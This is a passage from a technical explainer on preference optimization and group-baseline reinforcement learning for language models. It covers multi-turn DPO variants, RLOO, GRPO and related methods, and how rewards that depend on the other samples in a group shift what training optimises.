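The episode boundary stays at the end-of-response token. A longer episode needs different data, with labels that depend on what happened after the response. The derivation also assumes that adding a token to a text has only one possible result, which is no longer true once a user replies.

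### Pairs of longer exchanges

Developers build preference pairs from conversations in several ways:

- **Last turns.** The two items share the whole history and differ only in the final reply. *Olmo 3* uses such pairs because it would otherwise be unclear which turn made one conversation better. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, describes unrolling each conversation into one such example per assistant message.
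- **Full conversations.** The items share an opening and then develop separately. In *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), which trains assistants that use tools, the preferred and rejected dialogues can have different numbers of turns, and the assistant's moves include questions that ask for missing information.
- **Segments.** The trainer selects a few consecutive turns from each of two conversations and leaves out the rest.

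Text that both items in a pair share has the same log-ratio in each, so it cancels out of the DPO loss. Last-turn pairs therefore don't train the model on an earlier clarifying question, but full-conversation pairs can if only one of the conversations contains it.

#### The luck of the reply

Suppose a judge scores each conversation after the model's last message, and call that score u. Let V(x_h) be the value of the dialogue at the start of turn h. For the optimal policy, the log-ratio of a message is again a change in value:

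β · log( π*(y_h | x_h) / π_ref(y_h | x_h) ) = Q(x_h, y_h) − V(x_h)

For the last message, Q is simply u. For any earlier message, the user has yet to reply, so Q is the average of V(x_{h+1}) over the possible replies. Adding up the turns and solving for the score gives

u = β · Σ log( π* / π_ref ) + V(x_1) + Σ [ V(x_{h+1}) − average V(x_{h+1}) ]

where the last sum runs over all turns but the final one. Two conversations with the same opening share V(x_1), which cancels. The last sum doesn't. It measures luck: how much better or worse each actual reply left the conversation than an average reply would have.

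The spreadsheet example shows the size of this term if one ignores the KL penalty. Guessing the user's program scores 0.62 on average, but a right guess scores 0.9, so 0.28 of that score is luck. Asking a clarifying question scores 0.73 on average and 0.8 when the user answers, so 0.07 of that score is luck. The right guess therefore scores 0.1 more than the answered question, but subtracting the 0.21 difference in luck gives −0.11, the difference between the two averages. The same correction works for a wrong guess, which scores 0.6 less than the answered question but had 0.49 less luck, again giving −0.11.

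#### Three ways to deal with the extra terms

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, avoid the problem by choosing a setting without luck, in which a model solves mathematics questions by writing code and reading its output. The same code normally gives the same output, so the last sum is zero. Their loss, multi-turn DPO (M-DPO), adds up the log-ratios of the model's own messages and masks the interpreter's output. Over repeated rounds of sampling and training, M-DPO raised the MATH benchmark score of a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Gemma model from 46.1% to 51.2%.

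Xiong and colleagues warn that the same loss is biased for conversations with a person or another language model. The bias grows with the variance of the replies' effect on the conversation's value, so it should be small when replies hardly matter. They suggest training a value network to estimate how much of this effect is due to chance and subtracting that amount as a margin inside the loss, but they leave this for future work. It would also bring back much of the machinery DPO was meant to remove.

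*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) changes the penalty instead. Its method, DMPO, penalises the policy for departing from the reference in how often it visits each combination of dialogue state and message (the state-action occupancy measure). This makes the normalising constant Z the same for every state, but Z still appears once per turn, so longer conversations contain more copies of it. DMPO divides by a discounted measure of length to make the copies cancel.

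The resulting loss gives more weight to early messages. With γ = 0.9 and four turns, the weights are 1, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.21. Ordinary discounting, by contrast, reduces the credit an early message receives for a distant reward. In DMPO, the label reflects the whole conversation, and the early messages receive most of the update. Shi and colleagues concede that, in general, no loss can optimise their objective exactly, and call DMPO a good approximation. On clean data, DMPO's advantage over a DPO-based method was tiny on a shopping task (an average reward of 0.701 against 0.698) and larger on familiar types of science task (0.724 against 0.685).

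Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, object that DMPO applies the discount twice and never justifies its division by length. Their segment-level DPO keeps the occupancy measure but gives both items the same number of turns, so the Z terms cancel. However, SDPO's loss weights all messages equally, which the published derivation does not justify. The occupancy of a late message includes the probabilities of all the messages before it, so substituting it into the loss should give early messages more weight, as in DMPO. Shi and colleagues' reservation about exactness also applies to any method built on the same penalty.

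#### How many turns to train on

SDPO trains agents for SOTOPIA, a set of role-plays in which two characters with private goals negotiate, compete or cooperate. GPT-4o finds a weak message in a poor conversation, and the agent replays the conversation five times from just before that message. If the best replay is better than the original, GPT-4o selects the turns that made the difference, and SDPO pairs them with a segment of equal length from the original.

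Replaying from the weak message gives the other character less room to vary its behaviour than starting over does. Some luck remains, and picking the best of five replays favours those in which the other character happened to be accommodating.

Ma and colleagues tested how the length of the segments affects an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B. The scores show how well it achieved its goals, from 0 to 10, with a copy of itself or GPT-4o as its partner:

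| Turns in each segment | Partner: itself | Partner: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| 3 | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| 5 | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Chosen by GPT-4o for each pair | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| All remaining turns, lengths may differ | 8.19 | 7.97 |

Training on three turns clearly beat training on one. The smaller gaps are less convincing because each figure comes from a single test run. GPT-4o chose a length of three for 89% of the pairs. The fourth and fifth trained agents in the table therefore had very different segments, but the agent with a fixed length of three and the agent with chosen lengths learned from mostly similar ones. The gap between the latter two shrinks from 0.16 in self-play to 0.03 with GPT-4o as the partner.

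Pairs with segments of unequal length did worse. With one rejected turn against three preferred ones, the self-play score was 7.77, below that of the untrained agent. When the rejected segment was longer (three turns against one, or five against three), training collapsed and the agent could no longer hold a conversation. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the Z terms that fail to cancel. Pairs with longer rejected segments may also lower the probability of more text than they raise, which could worsen likelihood displacement.

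All the trained agents in the table learned from labels that depend on the score of a complete conversation. Even with one-turn segments, a message can be preferred because of something that happened several turns later, so its incentivized episode extends to the end of the role-play. The segment length determines how many messages the update applies to. A developer who trains on single replies may therefore still be rewarding long-range effects, and can only find out by checking how the pairs got their labels.

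## Baselines taken from a group of samples

DPO uses comparisons between responses made before training starts, while RLOO and GRPO compare responses during training. The trainer samples several responses to one prompt from the current policy, scores each one, and compares each score with the rest of the group. The group's average replaces PPO's value function as the baseline, so the trainer doesn't need a second network to predict rewards.

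The reasoning below assumes that the reward model or answer checker scores each response separately. Much of it fails when a judge computes rewards by comparing the responses in a group.

### From group scores to advantages

RLOO stands for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. As Ahmadian and colleagues apply it to language models, the trainer

1. samples G responses, y_1 to y_G, to the prompt x;
2. computes the reward R_i of each response, including the KL penalty;
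3. subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other G − 1 responses;
4. multiplies each result by ∇ log π(y_i | x) and averages over the group.

The advantage of response i is therefore

A_i = R_i − (1/(G − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} R_j

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from the AI company DeepSeek, which used it to train models for mathematics and reasoning. It subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response's own reward, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

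A_i = ( R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G) ) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

GRPO also keeps PPO's limit on update size and usually applies the KL penalty as a separate term instead of including it in the reward.

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem four times, and a program gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the other three responses average 0, so the correct one has an RLOO advantage of 1. For GRPO, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73. The possible results are:

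| Rewards in the group | RLOO, correct | RLOO, wrong | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | −0.33 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.33 | −1 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| All equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(These figures use the standard deviation that divides by G, as in the formula that Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse. They set the advantage to 0 when all the rewards are equal. Software that divides by G − 1 would give 1.5 instead of 1.73.)

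A correct answer gets a smaller update when another answer in the group is also correct, even though its own text and reward are the same. If all four answers succeed or all four fail, the group produces no update apart from the KL penalty. Groups in which all four succeed become common as the policy improves. A policy that solves a problem 90% of the time gets four correct answers in about 66% of groups, and the computation spent on those groups is wasted. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2026) mentions a variant called DAPO that filters out groups whose answers all succeed or all fail. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answer.) Discarding these groups doesn't change the direction of the average update.

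### Why subtracting the mean is harmless

The table might suggest that a response benefits from weak competition. On average it doesn't, at least under RLOO. Let b be the average reward of the other responses. The policy wrote those responses independently of y_i, and the reward model scored them without seeing it, so b and y_i are independent. The average of their product is then the product of their averages:

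E[ b · ∇ log π(y_i | x) ] = E[b] · E[ ∇ log π(y_i | x) ]

The second factor is zero, because the probabilities of all responses add up to one:

E[ ∇ log π(y | x) ] = Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

Subtracting b therefore does not change the average update, which is still E[ R_i · ∇ log π(y_i | x) ], the same as for a response the trainer scores alone. A response that shares a group with three failures gets a larger advantage, but so would any other response the policy might have written in its place.

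GRPO's mean includes R_i itself, which breaks the independence. The damage is slight, because

R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G) = ((G − 1)/G) · ( R_i − average of the others )

In a group of four samples, every advantage is three quarters of the RLOO value. In the first row of the table, for example, it is 0.75 where the RLOO value is 1. The trainer can undo this by raising the learning rate by a third.

So far, the other samples change only the noise and the size of the steps. A larger group gives a steadier baseline. If individual rewards have variance σ², the RLOO advantage has variance σ² · G/(G − 1), where G counts all responses to the prompt. This is 2σ² for a group of two and 1.14σ² for a group of eight, so adding more responses beyond that improves the baseline little. Averaging the updates over more responses still reduces noise.

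### Dividing by the standard deviation

The standard deviation is harder to dismiss as a source of bias than the mean, because it depends on the response's own reward in a more complicated way. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when rewards are normally distributed, GRPO's advantage is a biased estimate of how much better a response is than average. Part of the bias is the harmless factor (G − 1)/G. The rest arises because an unusually high reward also increases the standard deviation that the trainer divides by.

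An advantage in a group of G cannot exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for a group of four. Rewards of 10, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. With RLOO, the best response's advantage would be ten times as large for the first group.

#### Small groups reward winning

Vojnovic and Yun work this out for a group of two. Each reward differs from the mean by half the gap between the two rewards, and the standard deviation is also half the gap. The better response therefore gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, regardless of the size of the gap. A tie gives both 0. Apart from the KL penalty, training then raises the probability of beating another response from the same policy. DPO also compares two responses, but here both are freshly sampled and the one with the higher score wins.

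Maximising the chance of winning can conflict with maximising the average reward. In the spreadsheet example, finished conversations score higher on average when the policy asks which program the user has, but those in which it guesses win 64% of direct comparisons.

Suppose a trainer scores whole conversations and the policy guesses half the time. The average advantage of guessing depends on the method and the group size:

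| Method | Group size | Average advantage of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Any | −0.055 |
| GRPO | 2 | +0.14 |
| GRPO | 4 | +0.05 |
| GRPO | Very large | −0.19 |

The advantage of asking is the negative of the advantage of guessing. RLOO trains the policy to ask, which has the higher average reward. GRPO with two or four conversations per group trains it to guess, even though each conversation has the same reward under both methods. Somewhere between four and eight conversations per group, GRPO switches to training the policy to ask.

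Each conversation's score doesn't depend on what the others contain, so the reversal doesn't mean that conversations are rewarded for harming one another. But the division changes how much a given score counts, and a bad guess in a group with other bad results is penalized less than you would expect from its low score.

In very large groups, the mean and standard deviation settle down to fixed values for each prompt. The reward part of GRPO's objective, according to Vojnovic and Yun, then becomes

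( average reward of the new policy − average reward of the old policy ) / σ_old

where σ_old is the standard deviation of rewards under the old policy. The division now scales all responses to a prompt equally, so it no longer favours frequent narrow wins over a higher average. It still gives prompts different weights.

#### Right and wrong answers

When rewards are only 0 or 1, every success beats every failure by the same amount, so the problem with guessing can't arise. Davis and Recht (2025) work out what training maximises in that case in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

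Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly. Suppose s of the other G − 1 responses are correct, and write b_s for the advantage that a correct response would then get and a_s for that of a wrong one. The average update from one response, with the others held fixed, is

b_s · Σ_correct ∇π(y | x) + a_s · Σ_wrong ∇π(y | x) = (b_s − a_s) · ∇p

because the wrong answers lose whatever probability the correct ones gain. The other responses can change only the number in front of ∇p. As long as a correct response gets a higher advantage than a wrong one would, training on that prompt pushes p upwards.

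The earlier table gives the values of a_s and b_s for groups of four. With RLOO, b_s − a_s is 1 however many of the other three samples succeed (1 − 0, 0.67 + 0.33, and so on). With GRPO, it is 1.73 when the other three all fail or all succeed, and 1.58 otherwise. GRPO therefore gives slightly more weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. The average weight is 1.62 at p = 0.5 and approaches 1.73 as p nears 0 or 1.

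Larger groups make the difference much bigger. The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is √(p(1 − p)), so in the limit the average update is

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The derivative of 2 · arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so this is the gradient of

h(p) = 2 · arcsin(√p)

RLOO, by comparison, maximises p itself. Both functions increase with p, but the arcsine is steeper near 0 and 1 than in the middle. Raising p from 1% to 2% on one prompt adds about 0.083 to h, while raising it from 50% to 51% on another adds only 0.020. If the policy can't improve on both prompts, GRPO with large groups gives the first improvement about four times as much weight as the second.

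Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine, or any other rescaling, to p. For a single prompt, they all have the same optimum. A policy flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would also reach the same optimum whichever it maximised. The choice matters when a policy has to compromise between prompts, and it also affects how fast the policy learns each one.

Changing the step size can also do harm. Suk and Duan construct a problem in which every update points in a good direction, yet the success rate falls to zero because the steps are too large. In their simplified account of GRPO, the trainer also divides each response's update by the response's length. If two answers have equal advantages, each token in a 1,000-token answer then gets a tenth of the multiplier that a token in a 100-token answer gets. This scaling depends on the response itself and not on the rest of the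 group, but it favours short correct answers over long ones.

### Normalising over a whole batch

A trainer can also take the mean and standard deviation from a batch of responses to different prompts. Hu and colleagues do this in REINFORCE++, which in its basic form samples only one response per prompt:

A_i = ( R_i − mean(batch) ) / std(batch)

With 1,024 responses in the batch, any single reward has little effect on either statistic, so the bias from a response's own reward almost disappears. But each response is now compared with answers to unrelated questions. As with any baseline shared between prompts, the average update is still in the right direction, but individual updates are noisier.

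A second version samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the differences by their standard deviation across the batch. Suppose the batch has two prompts, with rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 for one and 0.52, 0.50, 0.49, 0.49 for the other. GRPO divides by each group's own standard deviation, which gives the best responses advantages of 1.73 and 1.63, so a lead of 0.02 counts almost as much as a lead of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation across both groups, about 0.31, gives 2.45 and 0.07.

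When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, GRPO enlarges trivial differences, which may be only errors in the reward model, until they look decisive. Hu and colleagues warn that the advantages "explode" in this case, but that overstates the problem, because an advantage in a group of G samples cannot exceed √(G − 1) in magnitude.

In the REINFORCE++ experiments, the benefit of batch statistics was usually modest. For general chat, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 46.7 on the Arena-Hard benchmark after training with REINFORCE++ and one response per prompt. With four responses per prompt, GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO scored 44.6. For mathematics with Python tools, the version of REINFORCE++ that subtracts the group mean averaged 24.1% across five competition benchmarks, compared with 22.6% for GRPO.

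The methods differed most when trained on just 30 competition problems. The GRPO model scored 95% on those problems but solved none of the following year's on the first attempt, while the REINFORCE++ model scored 71% on the training problems and 2.5% on the new ones. With 16 attempts per new problem, the REINFORCE++ model scored 40% and the GRPO model 0.4%. This suggests that GRPO memorised more, but few developers would train on so little data. Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, a much larger study by other researchers, which found batch normalisation only slightly better.

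Some batches contain users who want different things. Wang, Peters and colleagues argue in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) that shared statistics favour common preferences and those that are easy to satisfy. Their method sorts users into clusters and compares each reward with the past rewards of the same cluster. On a task of picking a user's next film from four options, the method was right 65.8% of the time, against 63.8% for GRPO. It also earned higher rewards in training with ten clusters than with one, which makes it in effect REINFORCE++.

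The criticism applies more to batch statistics than to GRPO. In the paper's formula, each GRPO group contains answers to one prompt for a single user, so the group's mean reward already reflects how easy that user is to please.

Normalising over a batch makes a response's baseline depend on what happens on other prompts, though it doesn't give the response credit for those outcomes. This dependence matters if one response can affect the situation another response faces, as in Carlsmith's cooperation game.

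### Groups of conversations

To apply GRPO to conversations, the trainer usually samples several complete conversations from the same opening prompt, scores each at the end, and gives every message in a conversation the same advantage. The group mean is a fair baseline for the first messages, since they all respond to the same text. By the third turn, one conversation may be close to a solution while another is recovering from a mistake, so the same baseline is applied to messages written in very different situations.

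Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, separate the effects of the situation and the message. Let μ be the average final reward of conversations from the opening prompt, V the average from the state that this conversation has reached, and Q the average once the policy has also written its next message. For a conversation with final reward R,

R − μ = (R − Q) + (Q − V) + (V − μ)

The first term is luck after the message, the middle term is what the message contributed, and the last is the advantage or handicap from earlier turns. A large advantage from earlier turns can make a bad message look good.

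Suppose the group mean μ is 0.5 and the expected reward V at some point in a conversation is 0.8. A good next message raises the expected reward to 0.9, and a bad one lowers it to 0.7. If the baseline is μ, their average advantages are +0.4 and +0.2, so the trainer reinforces the bad message whenever the policy writes it. If the baseline were V, the average advantages would be +0.1 and −0.1.

Li and colleagues call the inherited term a bias. It does bias the estimate of what one message is worth, but it is the same for every message that the policy could write in that state. If the trainer only subtracts a mean, the term cancels out of the average update, as any independent baseline does. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the cancellation inexact. In the example, training reinforces the good message more than the bad one, and since their probabilities add up to one, the good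 message becomes more likely and the bad one less likely. The inherited term still adds noise, which can be severe when conversations are long and groups are small.

#### Going back to the same state

Reverse-Turn Policy Optimization (RTPO) compares messages that start from the same state. The trainer first runs one complete conversation and saves the state before each turn. It then

1. returns to the last saved state and samples several alternative messages from there;
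2. scores the result of each and subtracts their average;
3. updates the policy only on the messages written at that turn;
4. moves one turn earlier and repeats the process, letting the updated policy continue each conversation to the end.

Each message still gets credit for everything that follows it, so the incentivized episode reaches the end of the conversation. The reverse order also keeps that credit current, because RTPO trains the later turns that use the answer to a clarifying question before it evaluates the question.

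Replaying requires the policy to generate more messages. With five turns and seven alternatives at each, it writes 110 messages, including the original five, compared with 40 for eight ordinary five-turn conversations. The trainer must also be able to restore a saved state, which is easy with a calculator or a simulated user but impossible with a real customer.

RTPO also addresses two sources of instability. Agents often work from a shortened history, while the training software recomputes their probabilities using the full one. When conversations finish at different times, training may update the policy on short ones while long ones are still running, so the long ones come from an outdated policy.

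Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use a calculator and web search. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 37.0 before training, 53.7 after GRPO and 61.7 after RTPO. It scored 57.7 after SeeUPO, which also trains the turns in reverse order but uses the full history. RTPO led GRPO by 8 points, and the reported improvement of 21.5% is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the untrained model.

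Most of that lead may have little to do with the baseline. When the researchers gave every method the full history, which removes the mismatch between sampling and training, RTPO averaged 79.1% on four mathematics benchmarks at the first attempt, compared with 78.2% for ARPO, the best of three rivals. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes the score on either by more than three points. The comparison also didn't include GRPO, so it is hard to tell how much RTPO gains from comparing messages in the same state.

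#### Finding states that match

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, get comparisons from the same state without sampling anything extra. Agents that browse a website or search a house often return to the same page or room. Their method, GiGPO, looks through a group of finished attempts for such repeated states and collects the actions that the agent took in each. It scores an action by its discounted return and compares that with the returns of the other actions from the same state. The final advantage adds this to the usual comparison of whole attempts:

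A = A_attempt + ω · A_step

The weight ω was 1 in the experiments. If a state occurs only once, its A_step is 0, and if no state ever recurs, GiGPO becomes GRPO.

One of the paper's examples involves a page of search results. In one attempt, the agent clicks on the wrong product, goes back, clicks on the right one and buys it. In another, it moves to the next page and never finds the product. Suppose the purchase earns 1 on the step after the correct click, and γ is 0.95. The correct click then has a return of 0.95, the wrong click has 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, and the move to the next page has 0. Subtracting their mean gives advantages of +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60.

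The clicks are ranked correctly, but the wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it. Two of the three returns also come from the same purchase. If the correct click had failed, the earlier click's return would also have been 0, so the correct click's baseline depends on the click itself. The proof for RLOO doesn't cover repeated visits within one attempt.

In practice the method worked well. Feng and colleagues tested it on household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), using two sizes of Qwen2.5 and groups of eight. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs:

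| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 69.7% | 52.1% | 75.5% | 65.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, subtracting the mean only | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |
| GiGPO, also dividing by the standard deviation | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |

GiGPO, which also compares actions taken from the same state, beat GRPO by 7 to 14 points. The extra comparisons added about half a second to a six-minute training step. Dividing by the standard deviation made much less difference than these comparisons did.

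These environments suit the method unusually well. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the step-level groups contained only one action. In open conversation, two users will rarely send exactly the same message after the same history, so almost every group would have a single member. The trainer could treat similar states as equal, which Feng and colleagues suggest but did not test. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes GiGPO as needing a rule for whether two states mean the same thing. A strict rule finds few matches in a conversation, but loosening it may group a user who is nearly satisfied with one who is about to leave.

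## Rewards that depend on the other samples

Sometimes a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. The reward may be the share of the other responses that it beats, a bonus for differing from them, or a bonus given to the whole group if any response solves the problem. A response can then change the other responses' rewards, so subtracting the group's mean reward is no longer always harmless.

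Suppose a trainer wants varied suggestions for a puppy's name. Every sensible name earns 1, plus a bonus equal to the share of the other samples that gave a different name. Two samples are Rex and Bella, and the third is either Luna or a second Rex:

| Third sample | Its reward | Reward of the first Rex | Reward of Bella | Its leave-one-out advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
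| Rex | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.25 |

Repeating Rex lowers the third sample's reward by 0.5 and that of the first sample to use Rex by the same amount, so the group's total reward falls by 1. But the third sample's advantage falls by only 0.25, because the repetition also lowers the baseline from 2 to 1.75. In the update, the harm to another sample therefore partly offsets the response's own penalty.

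### The α formula

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) derive a general rule for such rewards in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. The preprint is new, so other researchers have had little time to test its experiments, but the proof is short.

Let K be the number of samples in a group (G in the earlier formulas), and let r_k be the reward of sample k. The policy draws the samples independently, and the reward treats a sample's groupmates alike, so their order doesn't matter. Two quantities describe what a response y does on average:

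- own(y) is the average reward that y itself receives.
- ext(y) is the average total reward of the other K − 1 samples when y is in the group. Economists would call a change in this quantity an externality.

Suppose the trainer multiplies the gradient of sample k by the reward of another sample, j. Averaging first over everything except y_k gives

E[ r_j · ∇ log π(y_k | x) ] = E[ E[ r_j | y_k ] · ∇ log π(y_k | x) ]

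Summing over all the other samples turns the inner average into ext(y_k). The same step with the sample's own reward gives own(y_k). Any method that combines these rewards linearly therefore has an average update per sample of

E[ ( own(y) + α · ext(y) ) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The value of α depends on what the trainer multiplies the gradient by:

- With the sample's own reward, minus a constant or some other baseline that doesn't depend on the sample, α is 0.
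- With the total reward of the group, α is +1. This is the true gradient of the group's average reward.
- With the sample's own reward minus the average of the others, as in RLOO, α is −1/(K − 1).

GRPO without division by the standard deviation has the same α as RLOO but takes slightly smaller steps. When the reward model scores each response separately, ext(y) is the same for every y, so it drops out and α has no effect.

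In the example, the second Rex lowers its own reward by 0.5 and the others' total by 0.5. The formula gives −1 for α = +1, −0.5 for α = 0, and −0.25 for α = −1/2, the leave-one-out value of α for three samples.

Gao and colleagues describe the leave-one-out case as a tournament in which each sample's payoff is its reward minus the average of its rivals' rewards, so the payoffs always add up to zero. They compare this with natural selection in small populations, which can favour spite because an animal gains relative to its rivals by harming them. Larger groups bring α closer to 0 but never make it positive.

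A developer might reasonably want α = +1, to improve the set of responses, or α = 0, to improve each response given the others. Gao and colleagues argue that nobody would want to reward a response for lowering the others' scores.

### How two samples hide a diversity bonus

Developers add diversity bonuses because ordinary correctness rewards do nothing to keep a policy's answers varied. Every correct response in a GRPO group gets the same advantage. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the objective therefore does not depend on how the policy spreads its probability among correct answers.

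With two samples, a bonus for being different is usually symmetric, meaning that both receive the same amount. If their separate quality scores are q_1 and q_2 and the bonus is λ · d, then

r_1 − r_2 = (q_1 + λd) − (q_2 + λd) = q_1 − q_2

The bonus cancels in every group, not just on average. Two equally good names both get an advantage of 0, whether they are Rex and Bella or Rex and Rex. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't restore the bonus, because it only rescales the same difference to +1 or −1.

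In larger groups, each sample's bonus is its average distance from the K − 1 others. Let Φ(y) be the average distance between y and a random response from the policy. On average, y receives a bonus of Φ(y) and adds Φ(y) to the others' total, because its distance from each of them contributes to that sample's bonus with weight 1/(K − 1). The bonus therefore has a weight of 1 + α in the update. This weight is 2 for the true group gradient, 1 for α = 0 and (K − 2)/(K − 1) for RLOO and GRPO. As a fraction of the weight in the true gradient, GRPO's weight is zero with two samples, 1/3 with four and 3/7 with eight.

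For symmetric bonuses, a developer with at least three samples can correct this by multiplying the coefficient λ by 3 for four samples or by 7/3 for eight. The published methods with symmetric bonuses that Gao and colleagues list use 8 to 64 samples, so GRPO would keep nearly half of the intended weight. Developers who chose λ by trial and error may have unknowingly made up some of the difference.

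Multiplying quality by diversity causes a problem that is harder to correct. DARLING, for example, uses a reward of the form q · (1 + λD), where q is the response's quality and D is its average distance from the others in its group. Suppose two responses have qualities of 0.9 and 0.7, and λ is 2. If they are identical in meaning (D = 0), their rewards differ by 0.2. If they are as different as possible (D = 1), the rewards are 2.7 and 2.1, a difference of 0.6. With two samples, GRPO therefore pushes hardest towards the better response in the most diverse pairs, and raising λ makes this worse. No value of λ fully corrects such a reward at any group size. In exact calculations on small problems, the best value recovered on average 11% of the optimal group reward with two samples, 89% with four and 96% with eight, so careful tuning would have solved most of the problem for groups of eight.

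### Crediting a response for what it adds

Team-GRPO, the correction that Gao and colleagues propose, sets α to +1. Let R(S) be the total reward of a set of samples S, calculated as if S were the whole group. The advantage of sample k is

A_k = R(all K samples) − (K/(K − 1)) · R(the samples without k)

The second term doesn't depend on sample k, so it is a valid baseline. The advantage is K times the change sample k makes to the group's average reward.

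Rex, Rex and Bella earn a total reward of 1.5 + 1.5 + 2 = 5. Without Bella, the two copies of Rex would earn 1 each, so Bella's advantage is 5 − 1.5 × 2 = 2. Without one Rex, the remaining names would earn 2 each, so each Rex has an advantage of 5 − 1.5 × 4 = −1. RLOO gives advantages of 0.5 for Bella and −0.25 for each Rex, which have the same signs but are a quarter of the size. If the names also differed in quality, the quality signal could easily outweigh RLOO's weaker diversity signal.

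When the reward comes from distances between pairs of responses, the trainer already has the numbers it needs. If a judge scores the set as a whole, the method needs K more judgements per group. With only two samples, removing one leaves no distance to measure, so the trainer estimates the baseline from the other sample and the rest of the batch. Updates had 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of RLOO updates for the groups of four or more that Gao and colleagues checked.

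*Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares whole groups instead. The trainer draws several groups for the same condition, gives each group one diversity score and subtracts from it the average score of the other groups. The other groups are independent of the samples in the group being scored, so the original argument for leave-one-out baselines applies, with groups in place of single responses.

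### Matching a range of opinions

Gao and colleagues tested their formula on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The aim was for its answers to vary as people's do, so that if 60% of a country's adults say yes, the model says yes 60% of the time.

If t(y) is the share of people who give answer y, the reward for a sample is

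r_k = 2 · t(y_k) − (share of the other samples with the same answer)

The group's average reward is highest when the policy's probabilities match t. The own term is 2t(y) − π(y), and each sample also lowers the others' rewards by π(y) in total, apart from a constant. Training therefore pushes on

2 · t(y) − (1 + α) · π(y)

and it stops when this quantity is equal for all the answers still in use. With α = +1, that happens at π = t. GRPO with two samples has α = −1, so the second term disappears and the most popular answer always wins. The table gives the predicted result for a question on which people split 60/40, followed by the measured error after 200 training steps. The error is the squared distance between the model's answer distribution and the human one, averaged over 1,154 test items from 510 questions that were not in the training data.

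| Method | Samples per question | Predicted split | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 0.20 |
| GRPO | 2 | 100/0 | 0.49 |
| GRPO | 4 | 80/20 | 0.18 |
| GRPO | 8 | 73/27 | 0.18 |
| Own reward only (α = 0) | 2 | 70/30 | 0.13 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 60/40 | 0.08 |
| Team-GRPO | 4 | 60/40 | 0.07 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 60/40 | 0.08 |

After two-sample GRPO, on 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's answers were the same. GRPO with four or eight samples did slightly better than no training, so the worst failure is specific to pairs, but its error was still more than twice that of Team-GRPO. Across 13 configurations, the formula's predictions of how often the model would give its most common answer had a correlation of 0.995 with the measured values.

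Poly-EPO, a rival method that averages over many subsets of the samples, did about as well as Team-GRPO with four and eight samples. This result supports the formula, because both methods estimate the gradient for α = +1. It also means a developer with enough samples doesn't need Team-GRPO.

The second large experiment used the DARLING reward on open-ended requests, with three training runs for each group size. It measured results on NoveltyBench, which draws ten answers per prompt, counts the distinct ones and calculates a "utility" score that combines variety with quality. The untrained model gave 4.33 distinct answers and scored 4.01 for utility. With two training samples per prompt, GRPO lowered these to 2.65 and 3.44, while Team-GRPO raised them to 4.56 and 4.61. With eight, GRPO reached 3.51 and 4.12, and Team-GRPO reached 4.55 and 4.68.

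When asked to pick a random prime number below 50, the model trained with two-sample GRPO chose 23 in seven of ten answers, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. However, two-sample GRPO improved single answers more. The average quality of the first answer rose from 7.58 before training to 9.04 with two-sample GRPO and 8.51 with Team-GRPO. The diversity bonus was not meant to improve single answers, and a developer whose users see only one answer might prefer the GRPO model.

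### Win rates always add up to the same total

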